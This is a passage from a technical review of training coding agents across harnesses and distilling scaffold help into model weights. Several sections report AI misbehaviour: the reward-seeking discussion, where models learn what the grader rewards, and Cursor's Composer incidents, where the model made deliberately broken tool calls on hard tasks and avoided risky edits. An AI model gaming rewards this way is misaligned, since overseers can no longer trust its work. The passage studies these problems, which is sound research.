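|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego, 32B | OpenHands | +23.6 | +21.0 | −10.0 | +29.6 |
| Nebius, 30B | OpenHands | +24.5 | +19.2 | +8.2 | +6.4 |
| SERA, 32B | Another pipeline | +25.2 | +10.2 | +17.4 | +18.4 |
| Nex-N1, 32B | Several formats | +21.5 | +27.6 | +7.8 | +7.6 |

SWE-Lego scored 52.6% in OpenHands, its training harness, and 37.6% in mini-swe-agent. Its gain over the untrained model was still larger in mini-swe-agent, where the untrained model scored only 8.0%. In OpenCode, SWE-Lego scored below the untrained model because OpenCode couldn't parse the format of its tool calls, and most of its runs contained no usable action. The OpenHands scores are less reliable than the others because the models' developers reported them.

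Thangarajah and colleagues also fine-tuned a model themselves, Qwen3-Coder-30B, without reinforcement learning. They trained it on 576 successful runs by another open model, GLM-4.7, in Claude Code. Each run contained a written plan followed by the work. None of the runs used OpenCode or mini-swe-agent.

| Test harness | No plan, before → after | Model plans first, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, version used in training | 42.8 → 52.8 | 48.2 → 55.8 |
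| OpenCode | 46.0 → 47.6 | 47.4 → 49.4 |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4 → 39.2 | 37.2 → 42.4 |

Without a plan, 16% of the gain in Claude Code carried over to OpenCode and 38% to mini-swe-agent. The paper's headline gains of 3.4 and 7.0 points in these harnesses are for the trained model with a plan over the untrained model without one. When both models have a plan, the gains are 2.0 and 5.2 points. The difference between two single runs of 500 tasks has a standard error of around 3 points, or somewhat less if both runs use the same tasks, so the OpenCode gains could easily be noise.

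The trained model scored slightly higher in a newer version of Claude Code, at 54.6% without a plan and 57.2% with one. The researchers didn't run the untrained model in that version, so these scores don't show how much of the training gain remained.

They argue that the model learned a general way of planning, but they did not train a comparison model on the execution steps alone. Familiarity with successful bug fixes may explain the gains equally well.

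The data company Surge AI reports larger gains from reinforcement learning. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 tasks written by Surge AI's experts. Training used a simple loop modelled on mini-swe-agent. The reward was the fraction of requested checks that passed, or zero if the model broke anything that had worked before.

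| Benchmark | Test harness | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | mini-swe-agent | 60.1% | 64.8% | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | mini-swe-agent | 31.0% | 43.4% | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | mini-swe-agent | 1.4% | 12.1% | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | mini-swe-agent | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.029 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 0.028 |
| SWE-Marathon | Claude Code | 5.0% | 25.0% | 0.089 |

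Only Terminus 2 and Claude Code were new harnesses, so the other four results show transfer only to new tasks. On SWE-Marathon, the model went from solving one of 20 tasks to solving five. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 result is stronger, but it compares Surge AI's own run of the trained model with a public score for the untrained one. When Surge AI ran the untrained model itself on DeepSWE, the model scored 4.5 points below its public score. A discrepancy of that size would change the 14.6-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but not erase it.

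The researchers didn't run either benchmark in mini-swe-agent, the training harness. The model improved in Terminus 2, but we don't know whether it would have improved more in mini-swe-agent.

Mehta and colleagues suggest that the model learned to finish its work, which is useful in any harness. On DeepSWE, half of the untrained model's failed runs passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour. In one task with 20 requirements, the untrained model built almost the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. In another task, the trained model had to write a decompressor without a reference program, so it first wrote a compressor to produce test files. The researchers mostly looked at tasks that only the trained model had solved, so these cases illustrate their explanation but don't show how often the new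 habits made the difference.

### Rescuing failed tasks with related harnesses

A developer can also use other harnesses during training to improve performance in the original one. In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 19 variants of DeepSeek Harness, each meant to fix particular failures. One reminds the agent to read every page of a long list of results.

During training, the model tries each task eight times in the base harness. If every attempt fails, a group of language models picks eight harness variants that seem suited to the task, and the model tries once in each. Training then uses these eight attempts in place of the failed ones. The new attempts may include some successes, which GRPO can compare with the failures.

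The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on app-based chores (AppWorld), bug fixing (SWE-Gym) and database work (DBBench). Scores are average success rates in the base harness, without the variants.

| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 17.5 | 56.9 |
| GRPO in the base harness | 49.0 | 22.5 | 64.0 |
| GRPO, failed tasks retried in the base harness | 51.9 | 23.3 | 64.7 |
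| GRPO, half the attempts in Claude Code | 46.7 | 23.3 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, fixed mixture with four variants | 47.8 | 24.4 | 61.9 |
| Harness-S | 56.9 | 28.8 | 71.0 |

Harness-S scored highest on all three benchmarks, and extra attempts alone don't explain its lead. On AppWorld, it used 3,032 attempts in total, while retrying in the base harness used 3,616. Scores are averages of three runs, and the standard deviation for Harness-S across runs was under 2 points.

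The trained model also benefited less from the variants. Choosing a suitable variant for each AppWorld task raised the average success rate by 13.5 points before training and by 4.6 points after. The fit to the variants is therefore about −9 points, so the model had apparently learned to do without much of their help.

So far this is closer to a removal test, because the variants share the base harness's tools and basic operation. Zhang and colleagues then ran the model on AppWorld and SWE-Gym in Claude Code and OpenClaw, both new to it. It did better there than a model trained by plain GRPO, and in Claude Code it also beat the model that had made half its training attempts in Claude Code. But it did worse in both new harnesses than in DeepSeek Harness.

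### Why the results differ

Differences in the size of the gains explain much of the apparent disagreement. The gains that carried over in the other studies were mostly several points or more. Le and colleagues had a gain of less than one point to transfer, so their result is compatible with complete, partial or no transfer.

Transfer probably also depends on what the model still had to learn. Kimi K2.7 Code could already solve many tasks, and its failures often came from a missed requirement or a poor test. Remembering every requirement helps in any harness. Qwen3-8B solved about one issue in twenty, and its small gain was concentrated in OpenHands, so it may have learned mostly how to work in that harness. This is a guess, because the two studies also differ in data, rewards and model size.

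Transfer also depends on how much the harnesses differ. SWE-Lego collapsed in OpenCode because of the format of its tool calls, and readout drift can lower a score even when the right actions stay the same. The Harness-S variants kept the base harness's format, which presumably made it easier for the model to carry over what it had learned.

Some harnesses also leave less room for improvement. Le and colleagues cite an experiment in which the developers of Polar, a training system, trained a separate copy of the same 4-billion-parameter model in each of four harnesses and tested each copy in the harness it was trained in. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 22.6 points in Codex, 6.2 in Pi, 4.8 in Claude Code and 0.6 in Qwen Code. A model trained elsewhere that gained only 0.6 points in Qwen Code would therefore have matched the gain from training there directly. A transfer result is best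 judged against what direct training in the new harness could achieve.

### Training in many harnesses

The usual argument for training in many harnesses comes from robotics. In domain randomisation, researchers vary the friction, lighting and object weights in a simulator so that a robot can't rely on any one setting and the real world becomes one more variation. Varying a harness's prompts, tools and layout could likewise discourage the habits that KAT-Coder's developers attributed to training in a single harness.

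Suppose a habit raises an agent's score by 4 points in one harness and lowers it by 2 points in each of three others. Training only in the first harness favours the habit, but training equally in all four discourages it because its average effect is $(4-2-2-2)/4=-0.5$ points.

Training under several harnesses works only if the model has to behave the same way in all of them. An agent can usually tell which harness it is in from the prompt and the list of tools, so it can learn habits that suit one harness and avoid them in the others. With four fixed harnesses, it may learn four sets of habits. Separate habits are harder to learn when there are many harnesses or their details keep changing, so training then favours behaviour that works in all of them.

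The experiments give this remedy only limited support. Nex-N1, trained on several formats, gained 27.6 points in Claude Code but under 8 in both OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. Le and colleagues also cite OpenForgeRL, a system for training agents in existing harnesses. Training one model in a harness called ZeroClaw raised its score by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, neither of which was used in training. Training in all three raised those gains to 9.5 and 20.3 points. The larger gains are a good reason to include a harness that users will run, but they aren't evidence of better transfer to new harnesses, because the model had now trained in OpenClaw and Codex.

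Training on a fixed mixture of harnesses may weaken a model in the base harness. In the Harness-S experiments, models trained this way did worse than those trained with plain GRPO on AppWorld and DBBench and slightly better on SWE-Gym. The total number of attempts was the same, so the models trained on mixtures had less practice in the base harness, where the researchers tested them. Using other harnesses only after the base harness has failed avoids most of this problem.

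### Varied training and reward-seeking

Behaviour that works in every harness isn't necessarily what the developer wants. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, at the same compute, favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward itself.

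A simplified example shows how training in several harnesses can favor a general strategy over habits specific to each harness. Suppose a strategy's score rises by 0.01 at each update in a harness where it works, and a one-unit lead in score makes one strategy $e$ times as likely as another. In each harness, a specific habit starts 5 units ahead of the general strategy, so it is about 150 times as likely. After 1,000 updates in one harness, both have gained 10 units, and the habit is still about 150 times as likely. If the developer instead spreads the 1,000 updates evenly over ten harnesses, each specific habit gains only 1 unit, while the general strategy still gains 10 because it works in all of them, which makes it about 55 times as likely as the specific habit in each harness.

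The general strategy could be to read the requirements carefully, or to work out what the grader will check and do that. The example also leaves out something that slows this process, which is that a model rarely tries an unlikely strategy and so gets few chances to learn that it works. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

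Changing the harness but not the grader may be a particularly weak defence, because behaviour that satisfies the grader is then rewarded in every harness. Varying the graders too would at least penalise tricks that work on only one of them, but it wouldn't necessarily discourage a model from working out, each time, what the current grader rewards.

Transfer scores can't reveal reward-seeking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on it. If it decides not to hard-code the answers to a test because a grader would probably notice, it is seeking reward without hacking it, and its code may be good in any harness. Reward-seeking could also lead a model to test its code thoroughly when it can't see the tests. Mehta and colleagues observed thorough testing, but nothing in their study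 suggests that reward-seeking was the motive.

The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3, from different stages of training, that their grader rewarded one thing and other people wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. A developer could check whether harness variety makes reward-seeking more common by running the same test on two copies of a model, one trained in a single harness and the other in many.

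## Distillation experiments: moving the scaffold's help into the weights

Training on reward does little to teach a model a step that its harness performs for it, such as repairing malformed tool calls. Distillation provides a training signal for that step by training the bare model to reproduce what the scaffolded system does, with the repaired call as the target. AlphaZero learns from its own search in this way.

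### A teacher with the scaffold and a student without it

In self-distillation, the same model plays both roles. The teacher reads $c(x)$, which is the task $x$ together with whatever the scaffold adds, such as instructions, retrieved examples or a plan. The student reads only $x$. For an answer $y$, the loss compares their predictions for each token, given the tokens $y_{<n}$ before it:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x,y}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_n \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c(x),y_{<n})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)\Big]$$

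Each update changes the student's raw score for a token in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.1, training raises the student's score for that token. The loss contains no reward, so the student learns the teacher's mistakes as well.

Either the teacher or the student can write $y$. If the teacher writes it, the student trains on good answers but gets no practice in recovering from its own errors. In on-policy distillation, the student writes $y$, and the teacher corrects the student in situations that the student gets into.

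The general method, context distillation, comes from Snell, Klein and Zhong's *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). They credit Askell and colleagues (2021) and Choi and colleagues (2022) with an earlier version for a single fixed prompt. A language model first answers from a long prompt, sometimes writing out its working. The researchers then fine-tune the same model to give that final answer from a short prompt, with no working.

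| Help given to the teacher | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions (overlap with reference answer) | 9.0 | 43.4 | 34.7 |
| Four examples of database queries (% correct) | 0.3 | 27.7 | 22.1 |
| Eight examples of database queries (% correct) | 0.3 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| Written working for 8-digit addition (% correct) | 0 | 93 | 95 |

The students absorbed between three-quarters and all of the help. With the database examples, distillation also beat ordinary fine-tuning, which reached 13.4% with four examples and 18.9% with the same eight. The addition result comes from a small model that the researchers had trained specifically to add. When they distilled addition into a much larger general model, its accuracy without writing out its working rose only from 1% to 17%.

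The student can also attach what it learns to the wrong cue. Snell and colleagues taught a model to link four numbered tags with four tasks, then reshuffled the tags and distilled again. The model scored 68% with the right tag and 61% with the wrong one, apparently because it had learned to recognise each task from the kind of text that came with it. Mixing the texts across tasks during training cut the score with the wrong tag to 16%.

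### Distilling two harnesses

In May 2026, Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, applied on-policy self-distillation to harnesses that call the model several times. They trained Qwen3-8B. The current model runs inside the harness and produces a final prompt. A frozen copy of the original model reads that prompt and acts as the teacher, while the student answers from the bare question. (They call their loss the reverse KL divergence, but the formula they print is the one above, which is usually called forward.)

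Zhao and colleagues' first harness, draft–verify, classifies texts using a memory bank of labelled cases. It looks up five similar cases and has the model draft a label. Then it looks up five cases with that label and five with other labels, and the model reads them all before choosing a final label. They used it on LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions, and on USPTO, where it identifies types of chemical reaction.

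| | LawBench, bare | LawBench, with harness | USPTO, bare | USPTO, with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 | 60.2 | 30.1 | 79.0 |
| After training | 69.5 | 68.4 | 90.8 | 83.6 |
| Change | +14.2 | +8.2 | +60.7 | +4.6 |

The fit to the harness is −6 points on LawBench and −56 on USPTO. The bare model gained far more than the scaffolded one, as it should if distillation works.

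But the student also scored well above the untrained model with its harness, so the harness's procedure can't be the only source of the gain. The memory bank held correct labels for the training cases, and those labels are useful on their own. GRPO, which used the labels only to score the model's answers, reached 62.4 on LawBench and 90.0 on USPTO without any harness. Ordinary training could therefore produce nearly all of the 61-point gain on USPTO. The student's 7-point lead over GRPO on LawBench is better evidence that the harness contributed something. All the trained scores are somewhat inflated, because Zhao and colleagues reported each method's best test result out of about 20 checkpoints.

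The second harness, plan–solve, is for competition maths. The model writes a plan in one call and follows it in another. During training the planner gets the reference solution, but the solver gets only the problem and the plan. At test time the planner works without the solution.

Before training, this harness raised single-attempt accuracy from 25.6% to 43.5%, averaged over four sets of problems. After training, the model's pass@8 was 69.5% without the harness and 69.1% with it. How closely the trained model fits the harness is unknown, because the scores before training are for one attempt and those after are for eight. GRPO's pass@8 was 66.6%, about 3 points lower. That gap is about one problem in 30, and GRPO was ahead on one of the four sets.

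Some of the harness's benefit may have come from its larger token limit. The bare model had to finish within 8,192 tokens, while the harness allowed up to 4,096 more for the plan. The distilled model wrote shorter answers than the original, so it may also have run out of tokens less often.

The plan seems to be a better teaching aid than the full solution. Zhao and colleagues also tried a teacher that read the reference solution directly. Its student did about as well at first, but after about 40 steps its answers became much shorter and its scores fell. Similarly, coding agents learned less from hints that nearly gave the answer than from general advice on how a repair works.

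One problem illustrates the difference. It asks for a coefficient that depends on counting ordered pairs, so 2 + 8 and 8 + 2 count separately. The harness's plan included this point. The student trained on plans solved the problem in seven of eight attempts, while the student trained on full solutions counted the pair once and failed all eight.

### When the harness makes answers worse

Putting the draft–verify harness back after training lowered the score by 1.1 points on LawBench and 7.2 on USPTO. Zhao and colleagues examine in detail one of the legal cases, in which two men fought a third, who had heart disease and died that evening of a cardiac event triggered by the fight. The correct charge was negligent homicide.

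Without the harness, the trained model listed both intentional injury and negligent homicide, which earned partial credit. With the harness, the five most similar cases in the memory bank all involved intentional injury, and the five contrasting cases were about unrelated crimes such as trespass and theft. The model answered only "intentional injury" and scored zero.

Misleading examples can't be the whole explanation, since the same kind of lookup helped the untrained model on average. The trained model may have had less to gain from good examples, so that the harm from bad ones now outweighed the benefit. It had also trained to answer from the question alone, so the harness's long prompt may have become less familiar, which would be a case of readout drift. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

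The distilled model also began citing specific earlier cases, although its prompt contained none. Late in training, it did so in 97.5% of its sampled LawBench answers and 90% of its USPTO answers, compared with 5% and 2.5% for GRPO. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model learned to reason from similar cases, as the harness does, but did not learn the contents of the memory bank. If so, the model may be inventing many of the cases it cites. The researchers had another language model check only whether each answer cited a case, not whether the case was real.

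### Teaching the decisions that a harness makes

An agent's harness also makes decisions, such as when to keep looking and when to stop. In October 2026, Yang, Chai and Wen (2026), in *Harness Annealing*, tried to move these into the model one layer at a time. Their agents answer questions about a code repository, which they can search and read but not change. Each harness contains the one before it:

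| Harness | What it adds |
|---|---|
| H1 | Tools for searching and reading files |
| H2 | Recent history, a progress record and detection of repeated actions |
| H3 | A fixed workflow: locate, read, connect, answer |
| H4 | Checks on the draft answer, with up to two further searches |

The teacher was GPT-5.5, a much stronger model than the students, so this is ordinary distillation, not self-distillation. GPT-5.5 worked through 464 questions in all four harnesses and produced 5,007 usable trajectories.

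Suppose that the H4 checker rejects a draft for lack of evidence and the teacher then searches again. A student that imitates this trajectory learns to search after a rejection. It doesn't learn to notice that evidence is missing, because the rejection was part of its input. Yang and colleagues therefore split each trajectory at its decision points into what the agent observed, a control judgment and the action taken. A judgment might be that the draft needs more support. Fixed rules generate these judgments from the recorded events, without another model. The loss trains the student to produce both the judgment and the action:

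$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(\text{judgment}_t,\text{action}_t\mid\text{observation}_t)$$

Training begins with trajectories from H4, then adds those from H3, H2 and H1 in turn. Each later stage also repeats some data from earlier stages. In some H3 and H2 examples, the researchers delete harness instructions from the input but keep the same target, so the student has to make the judgment unprompted.

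They tested every checkpoint of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model in all four harnesses. The scores below, out of 100, are for SWE-QA, a set of 720 questions. GPT-5.5 graded the answers against reference answers.

| Checkpoint | H1 (tools only) | H2 | H3 | H4 (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.93 | 62.92 | 67.28 | 66.79 |
| After H4 data (starting checkpoint) | 71.99 | 75.94 | 77.47 | 75.70 |
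| After adding H3 data | 77.41 | 77.15 | 75.10 | 75.66 |
| After adding H2 data | 77.00 | 76.62 | 76.43 | 76.45 |
| After adding H1 data | 76.30 | 75.12 | 74.43 | 74.16 |

The tools-only score rose from 71.99 at the starting checkpoint to 77.00 at the checkpoint after H2 data, slightly above the starting checkpoint's 75.70 with full support. The full harness added 6.9 points to the untrained model's score but took 0.6 from the later checkpoint's, which makes the fit about −7 points.

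The tools-only score rose 17 points between the untrained model and the 77.00 checkpoint, and 12 of those points came during training on H4 data, before the harnesses in the training data began to weaken. The last stage, which added tools-only data, lowered the score in every harness. The differences after the H4 stage are small, and each checkpoint comes from a single training run.

On the harder SWE-QA-Pro set, the tools-only score rose from 74.64 to 77.73, just short of the starting checkpoint's 78.25 with full support. A 35-billion-parameter model had less to learn from the harnesses, since even before training it scored higher on SWE-QA with tools alone than in any of the larger ones. The annealing stages raised its tools-only score by only 0.4 points, to 81.00.

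### Why plain imitation collapsed

Yang and colleagues also trained models the usual way, to imitate whole trajectories without splitting them or adding judgments. The table compares the two methods for the 9-billion-parameter model on SWE-QA. Each trained model in the table started from the untrained one and learned from a single harness's trajectories.

| Training method | Source of trajectories | H1 (tools only) | H2 | H3 | H4 (full) |
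|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.93 | 62.92 | 67.28 | 66.79 |
| Plain imitation | H4 | 16.51 | 60.21 | 61.28 | 62.19 |
| Plain imitation | H1 | 32.45 | 65.83 | 62.29 | 59.65 |
| With judgments | H4 | 71.99 | 75.94 | 77.47 | 75.70 |
| With judgments | H1 | 72.48 | 75.18 | 75.78 | 72.91 |

Plain imitation of full-harness trajectories lowered the model's score with tools alone from 59.93 before training to 16.51. Dependence on the missing harness can't explain the whole loss, because plain imitation of tools-only trajectories also lowered the tools-only score, to 32.45, even though the training and test harnesses were the same. Plain imitation also lowered the score with full support, so it damaged the model in other ways.

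Both of these models' scores recovered to over 60 once they had H2, which keeps a progress record and detects repeated actions. They may have been getting stuck in loops without it, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

The last two rows make it unclear how much the model learned from the larger harnesses. With judgments as targets, training on tools-only trajectories produced about the same tools-only score as training on full-harness ones. On SWE-QA-Pro, tools-only trajectories produced 77.52, almost as high as the 77.73 reached after two stages of annealing. Annealing had a clearer advantage on SWE-QA, at 77.00 against 72.48, but the annealed checkpoints had also trained for longer.

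Writing out the judgments seems to matter more than the order of the harnesses. Even that is uncertain, because splitting the trajectories also changed how much each token counted and how many updates the model received. GPT-5.5 both taught and graded the students, so some of their lead over the untrained model may reflect a style they share with GPT-5.5.

### Reward-weighted guidance as a teacher

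The teachers so far mostly supply a better procedure, but a teacher can also incorporate the reward itself. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (Peysakhovich and Berman, April 2026) showed this using a small language model trained to write molecules as text strings, with or without a list of properties the molecule should have. A reward function defines which properties are desirable, such as moderate weight and good solubility.

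Their guidance method draws a set $Y$ of property lists from real molecules and converts each list's reward into a standardised score $A(y)$. At each step it adjusts the log probability of every possible token $a$:

$$\log\pi(a)+\frac{w}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}A(y)\,\big[\log\pi(a\mid y)-\log\pi(a)\big]$$

As with images, $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.2 by default, 0.4 given a good property list with $A=1$, and 0.1 given a bad one with $A=-1$. With $w=2$, the adjustment is $\log 2+\log 2$, which multiplies the token's weight by four before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

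With eight property lists, guidance averaged a reward of 0.44 across 24 reward functions, on a scale where 0 is the untrained model's reward and 1 is the reward for the best combination of properties. Reinforcement learning reached 0.41 after 500 steps and 0.76 after 2,000. Guidance needs no training for a new reward, but this version runs the model nine times per token.

To avoid that drawback, Peysakhovich and Berman distilled the guided model into the bare one for 50 steps and then began ordinary reinforcement learning. The median reward rose much faster than when reinforcement learning started from the untrained model, and the molecules were no less varied.

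The method worked only as a short warm start. Longer distillation brought little improvement and eventually made the model diverge. Alternating between distillation and reinforcement learning helped with some reward functions early on but was generally unstable. The researchers suspect that the model's predictions for given property lists became outdated because training no longer updated them as the molecules it generated changed. Black and colleagues suspected a similar problem in image generators, where an old guidance weight no longer suited the updated predictions.

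### Distilling guidance into image generators

Guidance is in principle easy to distill into the weights. Both of its predictions come from the same network and prompt, so it adds no outside information, and the student only has to compute in one pass what the teacher computes in two.

Meng and colleagues introduced guidance distillation in 2023. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, their student takes the guidance weight $w$ as an extra input and learns to match the guided prediction. In the velocity notation used earlier, and leaving out a weighting factor, the loss is

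$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,c,w)-\big[v_\varnothing+w\,(v_c-v_\varnothing)\big]\big\|^2$$

A second stage then trains another student to use fewer sampling steps.

Jensen and Sadat (2025), in *Efficient Distillation of Classifier-Free Guidance using Adapters*, froze the original model and trained only small added layers, which amount to about 2% of its size. They measured the Fréchet inception distance, for which lower is better:

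| Model | No guidance | With guidance | Distilled, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT (ImageNet categories) | 12.57 | 5.30 | 5.03 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 49.94 | 20.94 | 21.09 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 60.30 | 22.82 | 22.98 |

On this measure, the students gained essentially all of the benefit of guidance, but they also showed most of the drop in variety that it causes. On DiT, recall, which measures variety, was 0.74 without guidance, 0.66 with it, and 0.68 for the distilled model.

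The choice of training images also affected DiT's distance, which was 5.54 when the student trained on real images with noise added and 5.03 when it trained on the noisy intermediate images from guided sampling. Retraining the whole network instead of training only the added layers gave a distance of 5.66. The fully retrained version failed completely at guidance weights outside the training range, while the version with added layers still made recognisable images. Jensen and Sadat's approach also keeps the original weights, so a user can remove the distilled guidance.

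Guidance plays an even larger part in training generators that need only a few steps. One popular method, distribution matching distillation, moves the student's images in the direction that the teacher considers more probable. It subtracts the same quantity for the student's own distribution, which a second network estimates. *Decoupled DMD* (2025) splits the resulting update into two parts:

$$\underbrace{(s_c-s_{\text{student}})}_{\text{matching}}+\underbrace{(w-1)(s_c-s_\varnothing)}_{\text{guidance}}$$

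Here $s_c$ and $s_\varnothing$ are the teacher's directions with and without the prompt. Training on the guidance part alone quickly produced a good few-step generator, but its images became oversaturated and training eventually collapsed. Training on the matching part alone was stable but gave much worse images. So most of the few-step ability came from building guidance into the student, and matching mainly kept training stable. Alibaba's image model Z-Image uses a version of this method.

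Work from 2026 mostly deals with the side effects. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hybrid Distillation*, find that the effects of guidance compound during distillation, so individual images improve but variety falls. *1.x-Distill* (2026) attributes part of this loss to strong guidance in the noisiest steps, which pushes the student towards the most common kinds of image. It turns the teacher's guidance off in those steps, because weakening it everywhere harms quality. *IB-Flow* (2026) also attributes visible artefacts to a fixed guidance weight. Matching can also fail without guidance. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Critic Matters for Distribution Matching Distillation*, trained ImageNet generators with matching alone, and some runs collapsed when the network that estimates the student's distribution was smaller than the teacher. Making that network as large as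 the teacher prevented the collapse.

Distillation can also make the help hard to remove. *Reflective Flow Sampling Enhancement* (2026) points out that a guidance-distilled model no longer has a separate prediction without the prompt, so methods that adjust the gap between predictions with and without the prompt stop working. Some developers may be able to avoid this problem, because *Perceptual Flow Matching for Few-Step Generative Modeling* (2026) describes a training objective that makes guidance much less necessary.

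### Help that the weights can't hold

The help that students absorbed in these experiments was either the same for every task, like instructions and guidance, or a way of working, like planning and checking a draft. The loss explains why help that changes from one moment to the next is different. Let $z$ be something that the scaffold looks up and the student can't see. For a one-token answer, the student that minimises the loss is

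$$p^*(y\mid x)=\mathbb E_{z\mid x}\big[p_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

which is the teacher's answer averaged over everything the scaffold might have found. If $z$ is a fixed set of instructions, the average is the teacher itself and nothing is lost. If $z$ is a price that is £10 half the time and £12 the other half, the best possible student gives each answer half the time, however long it trains. Each answer may still read as though the student had looked the price up. The cases cited by Zhao and colleagues' model may be an example, and so may the program outputs that Cheng and colleagues' maths model made up when it had no Python.

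Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction. They expect a student to absorb procedures fully, and to absorb the form but not the content of reasoning that relies on a memory bank. They don't expect it to absorb live web search, code execution or interaction with a changing environment. Code execution differs slightly from web search because a program's output often depends only on the question. In those cases the student has all the information it needs but would have to do the computation itself. A small network can learn to add eight-digit numbers, but checking thousands of cases one by one is too much work for a single short answer.

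Arguments support this boundary more than experiments do. Neither of Zhao and colleagues' harnesses used live tools, and Yang and colleagues left the file tools on throughout. Tian and colleagues came closest to testing it, and their fine-tuned web agent didn't reproduce the benefit of keeping an extra page in view.

Zhao and colleagues suggest removing any privileged material, such as reference solutions, from a harness before distilling it and checking whether the harness still helps. Their plan–solve harness passes this test, since it added 18 points without the solutions. If a harness stops helping, its benefit probably came from the privileged material, and distillation is then unlikely to preserve it.

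A model can still learn to manage a tool that stays in place. Yang and colleagues gave their 9-billion-parameter checkpoints 395 recorded decision points and compared their choices to continue or stop with those of the teacher-trained agent. Without the harness's instructions, agreement rose from 64 at the starting checkpoint to 88 after the last stage of annealing, on a scale where 100 is perfect. With the instructions, it fell slightly, from 96 to 94. The models read the recorded reasoning before each choice, which probably made the test easier than deciding alone.

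## Reports from developers of deployed agents

Companies that sell coding agents often train them in the same harness that customers use, and they have little commercial reason to test the models without it. Their reports usually describe larger training runs than those in the controlled experiments, but rarely include a control group, such as a copy of the model trained in a different harness. The companies also choose what to disclose, and they have products to promote. The public is unlikely to hear about hacks the companies missed, though they may describe ones they found and fixed.

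### Training on live use at Cursor

Most coding models are trained on simulated tasks. Jackson and colleagues explain that a user's computer is much easier to simulate than the user, so Cursor also trains Composer on real sessions. Cursor releases a version of the model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, and runs its own tests on the new version before releasing it. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens.

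The reward then depends on every rule in the data pipeline, including the one mentioned earlier that discarded examples with invalid tool calls. That rule created an incentive to make invalid calls on tasks Composer was likely to fail. Suppose a good result earns +1, a bad one earns −1, and Composer would succeed at a task 20% of the time. An honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0 because the pipeline discards the example.

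Training on the remaining examples makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely, even though none ever earned a reward. (Truncated sampling can make unseen tokens more likely in the same way.) On a task that Composer completes 90% of the time, an attempt earns an average reward of +0.8, and training makes broken calls rarer. Broken calls therefore become more common only on tasks that the model can recognise as hard.

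After Cursor's fix, a broken call in this example would also earn −1, so an attempt with any chance of success would be the better choice. Comparing several attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, would also have removed most of the incentive, because the remaining attempts' advantages would average zero even on hard tasks. But a live user normally gets one reply per request, so Cursor presumably had no group of attempts to compare.

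The second incident involved a reward based partly on the edits that Composer made. Suppose a good edit scores +1, a bad edit −1, and a clarifying question 0. Asking then has a higher expected reward than editing whenever an edit is more likely to be bad than good, which is reasonable for an ambiguous request. The incentive reverses once a good edit becomes more likely. Under Cursor's actual reward it never reversed, because of a quirk that Jackson and colleagues don't describe, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring that rate, and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

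Jackson and colleagues plot the editing rate over time but give no figures for the broken calls before or after the fix. They report an A/B test of an updated Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. They don't give sample sizes or margins of error.

The control group in the A/B test also used Cursor's harness, so the test can't distinguish a better model from one that only fits the harness better. If the first measure is the share of edits that survive, a model could also raise it with the second hack, avoiding risky edits. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the test came before or after the fix for that hack.

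They argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live training because real users notice when the model fails them. That may often be true, but in the editing case, Cursor's own monitoring caught the problem.

### KAT-Coder and the case for many harnesses

Cursor tries to match one harness as closely as possible. The KwaiKAT team at the Chinese company Kuaishou warns against training in only one. In July 2026, *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* described how the team varies the harness to counter the three kinds of overfitting mentioned earlier:

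| The model overfits to | What the team varies in training |
|---|---|
| Action format | Function calls, code blocks or tags |
| Context layout | Full history, recent history only, summaries or shortened outputs |
| Control flow | Simple loops or explicit planning and reflection |

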